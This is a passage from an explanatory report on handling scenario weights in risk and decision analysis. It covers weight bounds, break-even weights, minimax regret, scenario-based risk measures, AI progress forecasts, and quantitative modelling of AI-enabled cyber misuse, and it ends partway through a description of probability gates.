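Analysts who cannot agree on a scenario's weight can often agree on a range for it. Suppose that, in the running example, they keep the middle scenario's weight at 25%, let the severe scenario's weight vary from 1% to 10%, and give the rest to the mild scenario. The expected loss then lies between $4.1 billion and $11.4 billion. The chance of a loss above $100 billion varies proportionally more, from 0.28% to 2.5%, because nearly all such losses come from the severe scenario.

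Someone willing to say how plausible each weight in the range is can use the average weight instead of the range, because the forecast of next year's loss depends only on that average. If all weights from 1% to 10% are equally plausible, the average is 5.5%, which gives an expected loss of $7.7 billion and a 1.4% chance of a loss above $100 billion. Bounds are useful to people who are unwilling to judge how plausible each weight is, or who disagree about it.

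### Bounds from partial information

What analysts know about weights may be no more than a few comparisons, such as one scenario being at least twice as likely as another. Linear programming finds the highest and lowest expected loss that fit such statements. The analysts first maximise and then minimise

w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃

where L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the scenarios' expected losses. The weights must not be negative, must add up to 100%, and must satisfy the comparisons. Because the sum and the constraints are all linear, the highest and lowest values occur at corners of the set of allowed weights, so the software only has to search the corners.

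Suppose the analysts agree only that the mild scenario is at least twice as likely as the middle one, and the middle one at least three times as likely as the severe one. The allowed weights form a triangle with three corners:

| Mild | Middle | Severe | Expected loss ($ billion) | Chance of a loss above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.6 | 0.0002% |
| 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 3.8 | 0.05% |
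| 60% | 30% | 10% | 11.7 | 2.5% |

Two rough comparisons cap the severe scenario's weight at 10% but allow it to be zero. If the analysts add a minimum weight of 1%, the lowest expected loss rises to $2.7 billion and the lowest chance of a loss above 100 rises to 0.25%. Although a percentile is not a weighted sum, the 99% VaR also has an upper limit, which is the smallest loss with at most a 1% chance of being exceeded under every allowed set of weights.

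The method also works when analysts know the probability of each event but not how often the events coincide. Pittarelli (2013), in *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities*, imagines a container in which 70% of the objects are black and 60% are spheres. White spheres could make up 0% to 30% of the objects. A bet that gains 540 if a randomly drawn object is a white sphere and loses 50 otherwise therefore has an expected value between −50 and 127. Assuming that colour and shape are independent gives 18% and an expected value of 56, but nothing in the data supports that assumption.

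Analysts should calculate bounds from the allowed weights, not from the highest and lowest exceedance curves. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that the band between those curves can contain distributions that no allowed set of weights produces, so bounds taken from the whole band can be too wide. Suppose one scenario has a certain loss of 10, and another has an equal chance of 0 or 20. The expected loss is 10 whatever the weights. But the distribution given by the highest curve has a mean of 15, and the one given by the lowest curve has a mean of 5. The running example avoids this problem because the same weights give the highest exceedance probability at every loss.

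### Break-even weights

A decision often requires less information than an estimate does. Suppose a government can require a safeguard on AI systems, and there are only two scenarios. The losses below include the cost of the safeguard (in $ billion):

| | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0 | 100 |
| Safeguard | 5 | 40 |

If the severe scenario has weight w, the expected loss is 100w without the safeguard and 5 + 35w with it. The two are equal when w is 5/65, or 7.7%, and the safeguard lowers the expected loss at any higher weight. Two advisers who put the weight at 10% and 40% can therefore both recommend the safeguard without settling their disagreement.

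In general, the break-even weight is the safeguard's extra cost in the mild scenario divided by that cost plus its saving in the severe one. If the saving were 30 instead of 60, the break-even weight would be 14.3%, so the estimate of how well the safeguard works deserves as much scrutiny as the weight. Adding scenarios also changes the break-even weight. With the severe-scenario saving at 60, adding a middle scenario that has a weight of 25% and in which the safeguard saves 5 lowers the break-even severe weight to 3.8%.

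If the severe scenario's weight is only known to be between 1% and 10%, the original two-scenario choice remains open, because the safeguard breaks even at 7.7%. The safeguard raises the expected loss by 4.35 at 1% and lowers it by 1.5 at 10%. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) describes one test for whether a range is narrow enough to decide, which is whether one option's lowest expected value exceeds the other's highest. This test can be inconclusive even when one option is better at every weight in the range. For example, if the severe weight is between 10% and 30%, the expected loss is 10 to 30 without the safeguard and 8.5 to 15.5 with it. These ranges overlap, but the safeguard is better at every weight. Comparing the two options at each weight avoids the problem.

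When the range includes the break-even weight, the government needs another criterion. Pittarelli discusses choosing the option with the best worst-case expected value over all the allowed weights. With a range of 1% to 10%, the highest expected loss is 10 without the safeguard and 8.5 with it, so a cautious government would require the safeguard. But Pittarelli finds this criterion too pessimistic in some cases, such as when it means choosing an option worth between 4.8 and 6.0 over one worth between 4.7 and 950.

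He proposes a compromise that takes a weighted average of each option's worst and best expected values. A more cautious decision maker puts more weight on the worst value. In the safeguard example, the government would require the safeguard if it put more than 74% of the weight on the worst value. That threshold corresponds to a weight of 7.7% on the severe scenario, which is 74% of the way from 1% to 10% and matches the break-even weight found earlier. In this example, choosing a degree of caution is therefore the same as choosing a weight for the severe scenario.

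### Worst-case choice and minimax regret

Two popular rules use no weights. Worst-case choice, also called minimax, selects the option whose largest loss is smallest. The largest loss is 100 without the safeguard and 40 with it, so minimax selects the safeguard. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the loss minus the lowest loss achievable in the same scenario. That lowest loss is 0 in the mild scenario and 40 in the severe one. The mild and severe regrets are therefore 0 and 60 without the safeguard, and 5 and 0 with it. The largest regret is smaller with the safeguard, so this rule selects it too.

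The two rules would give the same advice if everyone agreed that the severe scenario had a 0.1% probability, although the safeguard would then raise the expected loss from 0.1 to about 5.

Worst-case choice and minimax regret differ if the safeguard barely helps. Suppose it reduces the severe loss only from 100 to 98. Worst-case choice still favours the safeguard, because 98 is less than 100. Minimax regret does not, because using the safeguard has a regret of 5 in the mild scenario, while going without it has a regret of only 2 in the severe one. The main argument for regret in Anderson and Zachary (2022), *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, is that a scenario that is disastrous under every option should not determine the whole decision.

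Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost uniformly between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under worst-case choice and 0.329 under minimax regret. Minimising the expected cost would give 0.325, only slightly less than minimax regret. But equal probabilities suit minimax regret, because it treats the scenarios alike.

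#### Options that nobody chooses

Minimax regret has a defect that worst-case choice lacks: adding an option can change how the existing options rank against each other. Suppose someone adds a third option to the original table, a rapid expansion of AI use that gains 58 in the mild scenario and loses 200 in the severe one.

| | Mild | Severe | Largest regret, two options | Largest regret, three options |
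|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Safeguard | 5 | 40 | 5 | 63 |
| Rapid expansion | −58 | 200 | | 160 |

The government rejects rapid expansion because it has by far the largest regret. But its possible gain in the mild scenario adds 58 to the other options' regrets there, so the government now chooses to go without the safeguard. Anderson and Zachary prove that anyone can make an option win in this way if it is the cheapest in at least one scenario. They warn that firms competing for public contracts could exploit this by submitting proposals that they do not expect to win. Measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one makes such manipulation harder.

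Worst-case choice and minimax regret can also favour a compromise that no set of weights would justify. Suppose that, in two scenarios, the first option has losses of 0 and 10, the second 10 and 0, and the third 6 and 6. Both rules select the third. But whatever the weights, the first or second option has an expected loss of 5 or less, compared with 6 for the third.

#### The British electricity case

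*Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (Zachary, 2016) examines how National Grid, which ran Britain's electricity system, used minimax regret in 2015 to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. The company considered 19 scenarios, priced capacity at £49,000 per megawatt, and valued each megawatt-hour of unmet demand at £17,000.

As capacity increases, the regret from buying too little falls and the regret from buying too much rises, so the largest regret is smallest where a falling curve from one scenario crosses a rising curve from another. Zachary proves that two scenarios always determine the result when there is one quantity to choose and the cost curves are convex. Here, two minor variants, one with low demand and one with a cold winter, gave 47.8 gigawatts. Changing any of the other 17 scenarios would not have changed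 this figure unless that scenario became more extreme than these two. Anderson and Zachary show that with several quantities to choose, the number of decisive scenarios is at most one more than the number of quantities.

In this case the rule did no harm. Equal weights gave between 47.7 and 48.1 gigawatts, depending on which scenarios Zachary included. He attributes the agreement partly to the scenarios being fairly evenly spaced between the extremes. A set containing one remote catastrophe would not be evenly spaced.

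### Lending under four climate scenarios

*Modelling Robust Lending Decisions under Climate Scenario Ambiguity* (Palaisti, 2026) applies minimax regret to bank lending. It uses four short-term scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors, and covers $5.28 trillion of large shared loans across 16 sectors of the US economy. Palaisti estimates each sector's default probability from its debt and share-price volatility, adjusts it using the NGFS figures for 2027, and assumes that lenders lose 40% of a defaulted loan.

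| Scenario | Average default probability, one year | Expected loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0592% | 1.250 |
| Disasters and Policy Stagnation | 0.0897% | 1.895 |
| Sudden Wake-Up Call | 0.0634% | 1.338 |
| Highway to Paris | 0.0556% | 1.174 |
| Diverging Realities | 0.0556% | 1.174 |

A bank has to decide how to divide a new lending budget among the sectors, with no more than 12.5% going to any one. To minimise expected losses, it lends 12.5% of the budget to each of the eight safest sectors. Seven of these are the same in all four climate scenarios. The eighth is entertainment in the first two scenarios in the table and the car industry in the other two.

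Equal weights and worst-case choice both give entertainment the full 12.5%. Minimax regret gives it 8.87% and moves the other 3.63% of the budget to the car industry. This lowers the largest regret by 29%, which is only about $280,000 on $100 billion of lending, and raises the average expected loss across the four scenarios by about $140,000.

The sector figures can also be used to calculate a break-even weight. If the weight within each pair of scenarios is split evenly, the car industry is safer than entertainment only when Highway to Paris and Diverging Realities have a combined weight above about 67%. Equal weights favour entertainment because they give these two scenarios only 50%. A bank could discuss the 67% threshold directly.

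When Palaisti also counts the interest lenders earn, minimax regret reduces the largest regret by 69% compared with equal weights. This reduction disappears if lenders lose 20% or 60% of a defaulted loan instead of 40%, because every scenario then favours the same sectors. Palaisti therefore claims only that minimax regret helps when scenarios rank the options differently near a binding limit. The study compares average losses within each scenario, so it offers no evidence about which rule best protects a bank from extreme losses.

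### Risk measures that use several scenarios

A regulator who needs a capital figure rather than a choice between options can apply a tail measure in every scenario and combine the results. Wang and Ziegel's *Scenario-based Risk Evaluation* studies three such measures. Max-VaR is the largest of the scenarios' VaRs, Max-ES is the largest of their expected shortfalls (ES), and Average-ES is the simple average of those shortfalls. In the running example, at the 99% level, Max-VaR is $512 billion, Max-ES is $761 billion and Average-ES is $284 billion, while the mixture has a VaR of $118 billion and an ES of $233 billion. The two maximum measures equal the severe scenario's own figures, as if its weight were 100%.

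Max-VaR is an upper bound for the mixture's VaR. If the chance of exceeding some loss is at most 1% in every scenario, any weighted average of those chances is also at most 1%. Max-ES usually exceeds the mixture's ES, but not always. In a counterexample by Wang and Ziegel, one scenario has a certain loss of 1, and the other has a one in four chance of a loss of 2 and otherwise no loss. The average loss in the worst half of cases is 1 in each scenario. With equal weights, the worst half of the mixture consists of all the losses of 2 and most of the losses of 1, and averages 1.25. Averaging Max-VaR over all levels beyond the chosen one gives a measure that is never below the mixture's ES.

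Regulators and exchanges already use similar measures. International bank rules calibrate expected shortfall to the most severe 12-month period in the data, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange bases the deposits it requires from traders on the largest loss their portfolios would suffer across several hypothetical scenarios.

The theory still involves weights, however. Wang and Ziegel study coherent risk measures. Under a coherent measure, which must also meet other requirements, combining two portfolios never increases their total risk. They prove that, for scenarios that exclude one another and have no indivisible lumps of probability, every coherent measure based on the scenarios' loss distributions is the largest value in some set of weighted averages of the scenarios' expected shortfalls, which may be at different levels. A regulator who chooses such a measure therefore also chooses which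 weights to allow, and choosing Max-ES means allowing all of them.

Wang and Ziegel tested the maximum approach on share portfolios, using every 12-month window in the previous ten years as a scenario. Ordinary ES from the latest 12 months varied between 2% and 9% of a portfolio's value and was low just before the 2007 financial crisis. Max-ES stayed between about 6% and 9%. But for the portfolio of Apple and Walmart shares, it was high until 1998 because of the crash of October 1987. It then fell because that crash had dropped out of the ten-year record, not because crashes had become less likely.

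### Hidden weights and false precision

Anderson and Zachary object that minimax rules replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Zachary's formula for investments that reduce risk shows how much this can matter. Suppose a government can buy protection against AI losses, each extra unit cuts the expected loss by the same percentage in every scenario, and some protection is worthwhile even in the mild one. Minimax regret then leads to the same spending as minimising expected cost with an unprotected expected loss of

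(L_high − L_low) / (ln L_high − ln L_low)

where L_high and L_low are the expected losses in the most and least severe scenarios. In the running example these are 82.4 and 1.65, so the government would spend as if the expected loss were $20.7 billion instead of $7.3 billion. With only those two scenarios, that corresponds to a severe weight of 24%.

Suppose an analyst adds a catastrophe that is ten times as costly as the severe scenario and that everyone gives a one in a thousand chance. The implied expected loss jumps to $132 billion, the same as if the catastrophe had a weight of 16% and the mild scenario 84%. In the original mixture, shifting 0.1% of the weight from the mild scenario to the catastrophe would raise the expected loss only from $7.3 billion to $8.2 billion. If the analyst leaves the catastrophe out, it has no influence. The rule's result therefore depends heavily on whether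 the analyst includes a given scenario.

Anderson and Zachary suggest using rough comparisons to limit the weights of extreme scenarios, for example by requiring each one to be less likely than a related central scenario. The planner then minimises the highest expected cost over the weights these comparisons allow. If the government in the safeguard example accepts that the severe scenario's weight is at most 5%, the highest expected loss is 5 without the safeguard and 6.75 with it, so it would not require the safeguard. This approach reintroduces judgements of probability, but the planner doesn't need an exact figure for each scenario.

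Calling a scenario plausible enough to list already involves a rough judgement of how likely it is, so the problems with exact weights don't justify ignoring probability. Defenders of weight-free rules usually reply to critics that exact weights are no better. According to Palaisti, NGFS guidance warns that probabilities for climate narratives can create a false sense of precision, a concern also raised in the older dispute over emissions scenarios. The warning is fair, since a published weight of 5% suggests that the analysts can tell 5% from 3% or 8%. However, a government that cannot defend 5% may still be able to defend "below 7.7%", which is all the safeguard decision requires.

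## Scenarios of AI progress in forecasts

Many AI forecasts are conditional on a scenario, such as rapid progress until 2030 or no government slowing progress down. To make such a forecast unconditional, a forecaster needs the probability of the scenario and a second forecast for the case in which it doesn't occur. Published AI forecasts often lack one of the two.

### Dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from LEAP, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and the public. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical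 tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Given such agreement, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The table shows what these views imply if one forecaster holds them all.

| By year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
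| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

This forecaster's overall median is the year in which the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. Linear interpolation between the figures for 2050 and 2065 puts the median at about 2057.

Late dates move more than early ones. The year with a 25% overall chance moves from 2039 to about 2042. The year with a 75% overall chance requires a conditional chance of 93.75%, so by the same rough method it moves from 2065 to about 2091. No year before 2100 has a 90% overall chance. The forecaster also can't give an average arrival date without saying what happens in the remaining 20% of cases, in which AGI may come after 2100, never come, or exist while most of the panel still denies it.

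A footnote to the Institute's post defines AGI more strictly, as AI that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Anyone combining the panel's dates with another forecast first needs to determine which definition applies.

#### Multiplying panel medians

40% by 2050 is correct for one person who holds both views, but it may not be the panel's median, because the expert with the median answer to one question may be far from the median on the other. In the next table, two invented panels of three experts have the same medians, 80% and 50%.

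| Panel | Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if so | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| A | 2 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| A | 3 | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| B | 1 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| B | 2 | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| B | 3 | 80% | 90% | 72% |

The median overall chance is 25% in panel A and 47.5% in panel B, while multiplying the medians gives 40% for both. The product would equal the median overall chance if the experts ranked in the same order on both questions. That is fairly plausible, since people who doubt that AGI will come this century probably also expect it late, but confirming it requires the individual answers. The Institute could use those answers to calculate each expert's overall chance for every year and then combine the results. The same method suits cases where experts disagree about both a scenario's weight and its loss.

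Medians also don't show how far the experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts across LEAP's early questions to each expert's own uncertainty and half to differences between experts. If the same split applied to the date of AGI, a mixture of all the experts' forecasts would have about twice the variance of a typical expert's forecast. The range from 2039 to 2065 describes a typical expert's forecast, so it would be too narrow for the whole panel.

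#### Weights without losses

The panel also gave probabilities for how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Experts gave 35% to level 8 (comparable to electricity), 24% to level 9 (agriculture) and 11% to level 10 (the rise of humans), which leaves 30% for lower levels. These are proper scenario weights, but they come without loss estimates.

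The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the answers by an average level, which rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months among experts who answered both times. An average level is a poor guide to expected losses. Suppose, for illustration, that AI losses are 1 at level 7 or below and grow tenfold with each level above it. The expected loss is then 138, while the loss at the average level of 8.06 is only about 11. Level 10 contributes 80% of the expected loss.

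### Forecasts that assume progress at full speed

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures in August 2026, reports that the group's timelines have become slightly shorter and that the group is somewhat more confident in them. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

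These forecasts are conditional on progress as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out regulation, voluntary pauses and anything else that might hold developers back. Averaging them with unconditional forecasts would be a mistake even if both concerned the same milestone.

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance by 2030 if progress continues at full speed and a 10% chance if something slows it, and gives full speed a 60% probability. The forecaster's overall chance is 60% of 50% plus 40% of 10%, or 34%. If another forecaster's unconditional answer is also 34%, the two agree. An analyst who averaged the first forecaster's full-speed figure of 50% with the second's 34% would get 42%, even though both forecasters put the overall chance at 34%.

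Without the figure for slower progress, the analyst can still bound the overall chance. It is at least 30%, the contribution from full speed alone, and at most 50%, because slowing down should not bring the milestone forward. The range is wide because it allows for any effect of a slowdown, from none to preventing the milestone entirely.

The milestones usually also differ. A company might replace its programmers with AI years before AI outperforms professionals in every office job, so a forecast for the Automated Coder shouldn't be treated as a forecast for AGI.

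Some conditional forecasts don't always need to be weighted by the probability of their conditions. METR (2025), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. The participants predicted how fast AI would advance, and how society would change, under several hypothetical conditions. METR wanted the answers partly to help interpret tests of whether AI can automate AI research. If a condition is a test result that will be known soon, people can wait for it and then use the matching forecast. A government that has to decide before then still needs the probability of each result.

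### Economic forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) comes much closer to the running example, because the survey behind it collected both weights and conditional forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not people use it:

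- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes good literature reviews and handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, but it rarely solves difficult research problems.
- In the moderate scenario, AI runs semi-autonomous laboratories, completes programming jobs of up to five days, and writes novels good enough to publish after normal editing.
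- In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best human workers. It runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive and compresses years of research into months or less, and robots do nearly all household and factory work faster than people.

The next table gives the economists' average weights and their median forecasts for the United States. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in early 2025.

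| | Weight | Yearly GDP growth, 2025–29 | Yearly GDP growth, 2045–49 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| Weighted average | | 2.5% | 2.6% | 57.6% |
| Economists' unconditional forecast | | 2.5% | 2.5% | 58.3% |

The weighted averages are close to the economists' unconditional forecasts. This is a useful check of consistency, but a weighted average of panel medians is not an expected value. Some of the agreement also comes from the survey's design, since the researchers invited experts to reconsider if their unconditional forecast lay outside the range of their three conditional ones.

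#### What the survey shows about the spread

The economists gave 10th and 90th percentiles for the rapid scenario and for their unconditional forecast, but only a central forecast for the slow and moderate scenarios. The researchers therefore treated the unconditional forecast as a mixture of the rapid scenario and everything else, and calculated what mean and variance "everything else" must have.

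Some answers made this impossible. Suppose an economist expects growth of 2.5% overall, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, but gives a 20% chance to a rapid scenario with growth of 6%. Growth in the other scenarios must then average about 1.6%. The gap between 1.6% and 6% alone produces a variance of 3.1, about three times the stated total of 1, so the answers contradict each other. The researchers excluded such forecasts, between 5% and 20% of the economists' answers depending on the question.

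In the remaining forecasts of growth for 2025–29, differences between the scenarios account for only 5% of the total variance, compared with a third in the running example. The scenarios' central forecasts are just over one percentage point apart, while the standard deviation is about 1.4 points without rapid progress and 2.0 points with it.

Disagreement about the scenario weights contributes even less, at 0.3% of the variance, while disagreement about growth within the same scenario contributes 16%. Economists who want to resolve their differences should therefore focus on how the economy absorbs AI rather than on the odds of rapid progress. But each scenario combines programming, creative work and robotics, so two people may have imagined different versions of the same scenario, and some of their apparent disagreement about economics could be disagreement about AI.

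#### The rapid scenario and the tail

The weight of the rapid scenario has far more influence on the estimated probability of extreme growth. When the researchers mixed the individual economists' distributions, the 90th percentile of growth for 2025–29 in the rapid scenario was 6.4%. Growth above 6.4% therefore has a 10% chance in that scenario. Because the scenario has a weight of 14%, it adds 1.4 percentage points to the overall probability of such growth.

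The contribution of the other scenarios is less certain. If growth in them is normally distributed, with a mean of 2.3% and a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, they add about 0.1 percentage points to the overall chance, bringing it to 1.5%. More than 90% of that chance comes from the rapid scenario.

Other experts might reasonably give rapid progress a higher weight. When the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, its median economist gave it 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey. Doubling the average weight from 14% to 28%, and taking the difference from the slow scenario, would raise expected growth by less than 0.2 percentage points but almost double the chance of growth above 6.4%.

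The method of combining economists' forecasts also affects the tail estimates. In the rapid scenario, the median of their 90th percentiles was 5.5% growth for 2025–29 and 7.0% for 2045–49. A mixture of their distributions gives 6.4% and 8.4%, because it preserves the disagreement between them. The Forecasting Research Institute reports an 80% interval of 1.0% to 7.0% for growth in 2050 under rapid progress, which is the narrower range from taking medians of the percentiles.

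The survey cannot provide an average over the worst cases. Under rapid progress, about 14% of the mixture for labour force participation in 2050 lies below 45%, which adds roughly 2 percentage points to the overall chance of participation that low. The researchers grouped everything below 45% together, so the mixture does not distinguish participation of 44% from 10%. In their written answers, some economists mentioned war, social collapse and existential risk, which a growth forecast measures poorly.

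#### What the scenario weights mean

The survey offered no fourth option for futures unlike any of the three scenarios described. Respondents estimated the probability that each scenario would be the one experts most often chose as the best match at the end of 2030. The slow scenario therefore includes a complete standstill, and the rapid one includes anything faster than its description. The three probabilities together cover every outcome, but an economist's growth forecast for a scenario may apply only to the world described, not to the full range of outcomes included in its probability.

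An earlier LEAP question instead asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario. The average expert answered about 30% for slow, 48% for moderate and 22% for rapid. These numbers are forecasts of vote shares, not scenario weights, although they also add up to 100%. A forecaster certain of this exact split would give moderate progress a 100% chance of being the most common choice. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe an error involving this framing, after which the Institute revised its report and the post.

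Weights are also hard to transfer from one set of scenarios to another. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change. Applying the 14% that economists assigned to rapid progress to the extreme scenario would make sense only if the two descriptions covered the same futures. The paper also derives scenarios from survey responses. These may overlap with the other three, so an analyst should not treat them as additional incompatible scenarios.

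### Cotra's biological anchors

An influential forecast from 2020 relied on weights for hypotheses instead of storylines. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to date transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much computation it would take to train such a system, and used biology to suggest six possible answers:

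| Hypothesis | Basis for the computation required | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets quick feedback on each attempt | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with slower feedback | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with very slow feedback | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
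| Evolution | What all animal brains performed over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | | 10% |

For each year, Cotra estimated how much computation a developer could afford and how likely this was to be enough under each hypothesis. She weighted these chances by the probability of each hypothesis and added them to get the overall probability that the computation would be enough. If the chances in some year were 90% under the lifetime hypothesis, 60%, 30% and 10% under the three neural-network hypotheses, 20% under the genome hypothesis and zero under the evolution hypothesis, the overall probability would be 29%.

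The lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, which require the least computation, supply more than half of the probability of early arrival, although together they have only a quarter of the weight. Very large losses depend mostly on the severe scenario in the same way. An analyst worried about AI arriving soon should therefore examine the weights on the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses most carefully.

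The last row is a catch-all. If it adds no probability before the date in question, the probability conditional on one of the six named hypotheses being true must reach 55.6% before the overall probability reaches 50%. Dropping the catch-all and rescaling the other weights would raise the example's 29% to 32% and make the median earlier.

Cotra's own median was around 2050 when she wrote the report, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Later models depend less on biology. One, from Epoch, a research group that studies AI trends, estimates how much computation transformative AI would require by using scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with the computation used to train it. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the Epoch model's default settings give a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median of 2036. Those settings extrapolate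 past trends and do not represent the overall view of Epoch's staff, so the result is another conditional forecast.

The same post compares the model's inputs with answers from a 2022 tournament in which 169 people answered forecasting questions related to existential risk. Putting the median answer to each question into the model would bring back the problem of multiplying panel medians.

AI Futures originally based its Automated Coder forecast on METR's measurements of the length of programming tasks AI can complete. This method uses data on actual AI systems instead of guesses about the brain, but the forecaster still has to decide how long a task AI must be able to complete to qualify as an Automated Coder.

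### Scoring conventions are not scenarios

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a chosen success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's attempts.

The three figures describe the same model at the same time under different conventions, much as a company has one profit before tax and another after it. They don't exclude one another, so they are not low, middle and high scenarios. No future event will show that one of them occurred and the others did not, so a 30% weight on 71 hours would not be the probability of anything. Equal weights would give an average of at least 117 hours, which is not the model's time horizon under any of the conventions.

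Weights would make sense if analysts were asking whether 11.3 or 71 hours better predicts the length of the programming jobs that companies can hand over to the model. Experience could later support either answer, so each can have a probability. For other purposes, analysts should pick the convention that fits their question and report the other results alongside it.

The success rate used to define a task horizon is also a convention. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, and the median expert expected a longest horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The same model would have a longer horizon at 50% success, so horizons at the two rates should not be averaged together or placed on one trend line.

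Mixing scoring conventions can also make progress look faster than it was. A forecaster who scored older models by the strictest convention and GPT-5.6 Sol by the middle one would put the new model's time horizon at 71 hours instead of 11.3. If time horizons double every six months, the change in scoring alone would add about 16 months of apparent progress.

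## Alternative pathways in models of harm from AI systems

Few forecasts of AI progress include an estimate of losses. SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, instead models how particular kinds of misuse lead to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out its method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to cyberattacks. The method has to combine incompatible alternatives both when experts hold beliefs that cannot all be right and when an attacker can use only one of several routes.

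### From a scenario to a loss distribution

The analysts define each cyber scenario by a type of attacker, a type of target and a form of attack, which gives 560 possible combinations. They favoured attacks with a long record and removed combinations that were unrealistic, that nearly duplicated others, or in which they expected AI to make little difference. The nine remaining scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

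Four factors give the expected annual loss in each scenario:

expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For example, 100 groups that each make 20 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and damage of $200,000 per success, cause an expected loss of $20 million a year. If AI raised all four factors by 50%, the expected loss would be about five times as high, because the increases multiply.

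The analysts first estimate the factors for attackers without useful AI, using incident data and case studies. A specialist then reviews the figures. To test the review, the team falsified three of twelve probabilities in one scenario, and the reviewer questioned all three. This is weak evidence that the review catches errors, because there was only one reviewer and he knew some figures might be false. When the team raised one best guess from 70% to 90%, he called the new figures only "a little high".

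Next, experts estimate how the factors change with AI capability, measured by benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They assume that a given task is the hardest one the AI can reliably solve. For each factor, they then give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. With ten factors and five tasks, one scenario requires 50 sets of estimates from each expert. To save effort, the analysts skip steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. That is reasonable for a single step, but if an attack had four steps at 85%, making all four certain would nearly double its overall chance of success.

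The final stage is a simulation. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the distributions fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies the values. Over many runs, the results form an equally weighted mixture of the experts' beliefs.

Using one expert's answers for each run preserves the connection between them. Averaging each factor separately would lose that connection, as happens when experts disagree about both a scenario's weight and its loss. Weighting experts equally is harder to defend, because careless answers count as much as careful ones. In the cyber study, one estimate with AI was only a third of the figure without it, and one expert gave the same answer on a factor for every benchmark task.

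The simulation also leaves out links between a single expert's estimates. Suppose an expert thinks AI tools are equally likely to help a little (100 attackers with a 2% success rate) or a lot (500 attackers with a 10% success rate). If each attacker makes one attempt, the expected number of successes is 26, the average of 2 and 50. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives only 18. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model this link between the number of attackers and their chance of success.

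### Routes that combine and routes that exclude one another

An attack usually has several steps, and attackers may be able to complete a step in more than one way. The method uses three rules, called gates, to combine the probabilities. The examples assume two independent parts, each with a 30% chance of success:

- An AND gate applies when both parts must succeed. The probabilities multiply, giving 9%.
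- An OR gate applies when either part is enough and the attacker can try both. The chance that both fail is 70% × 70%, or 49%, so the chance of success is 51%.
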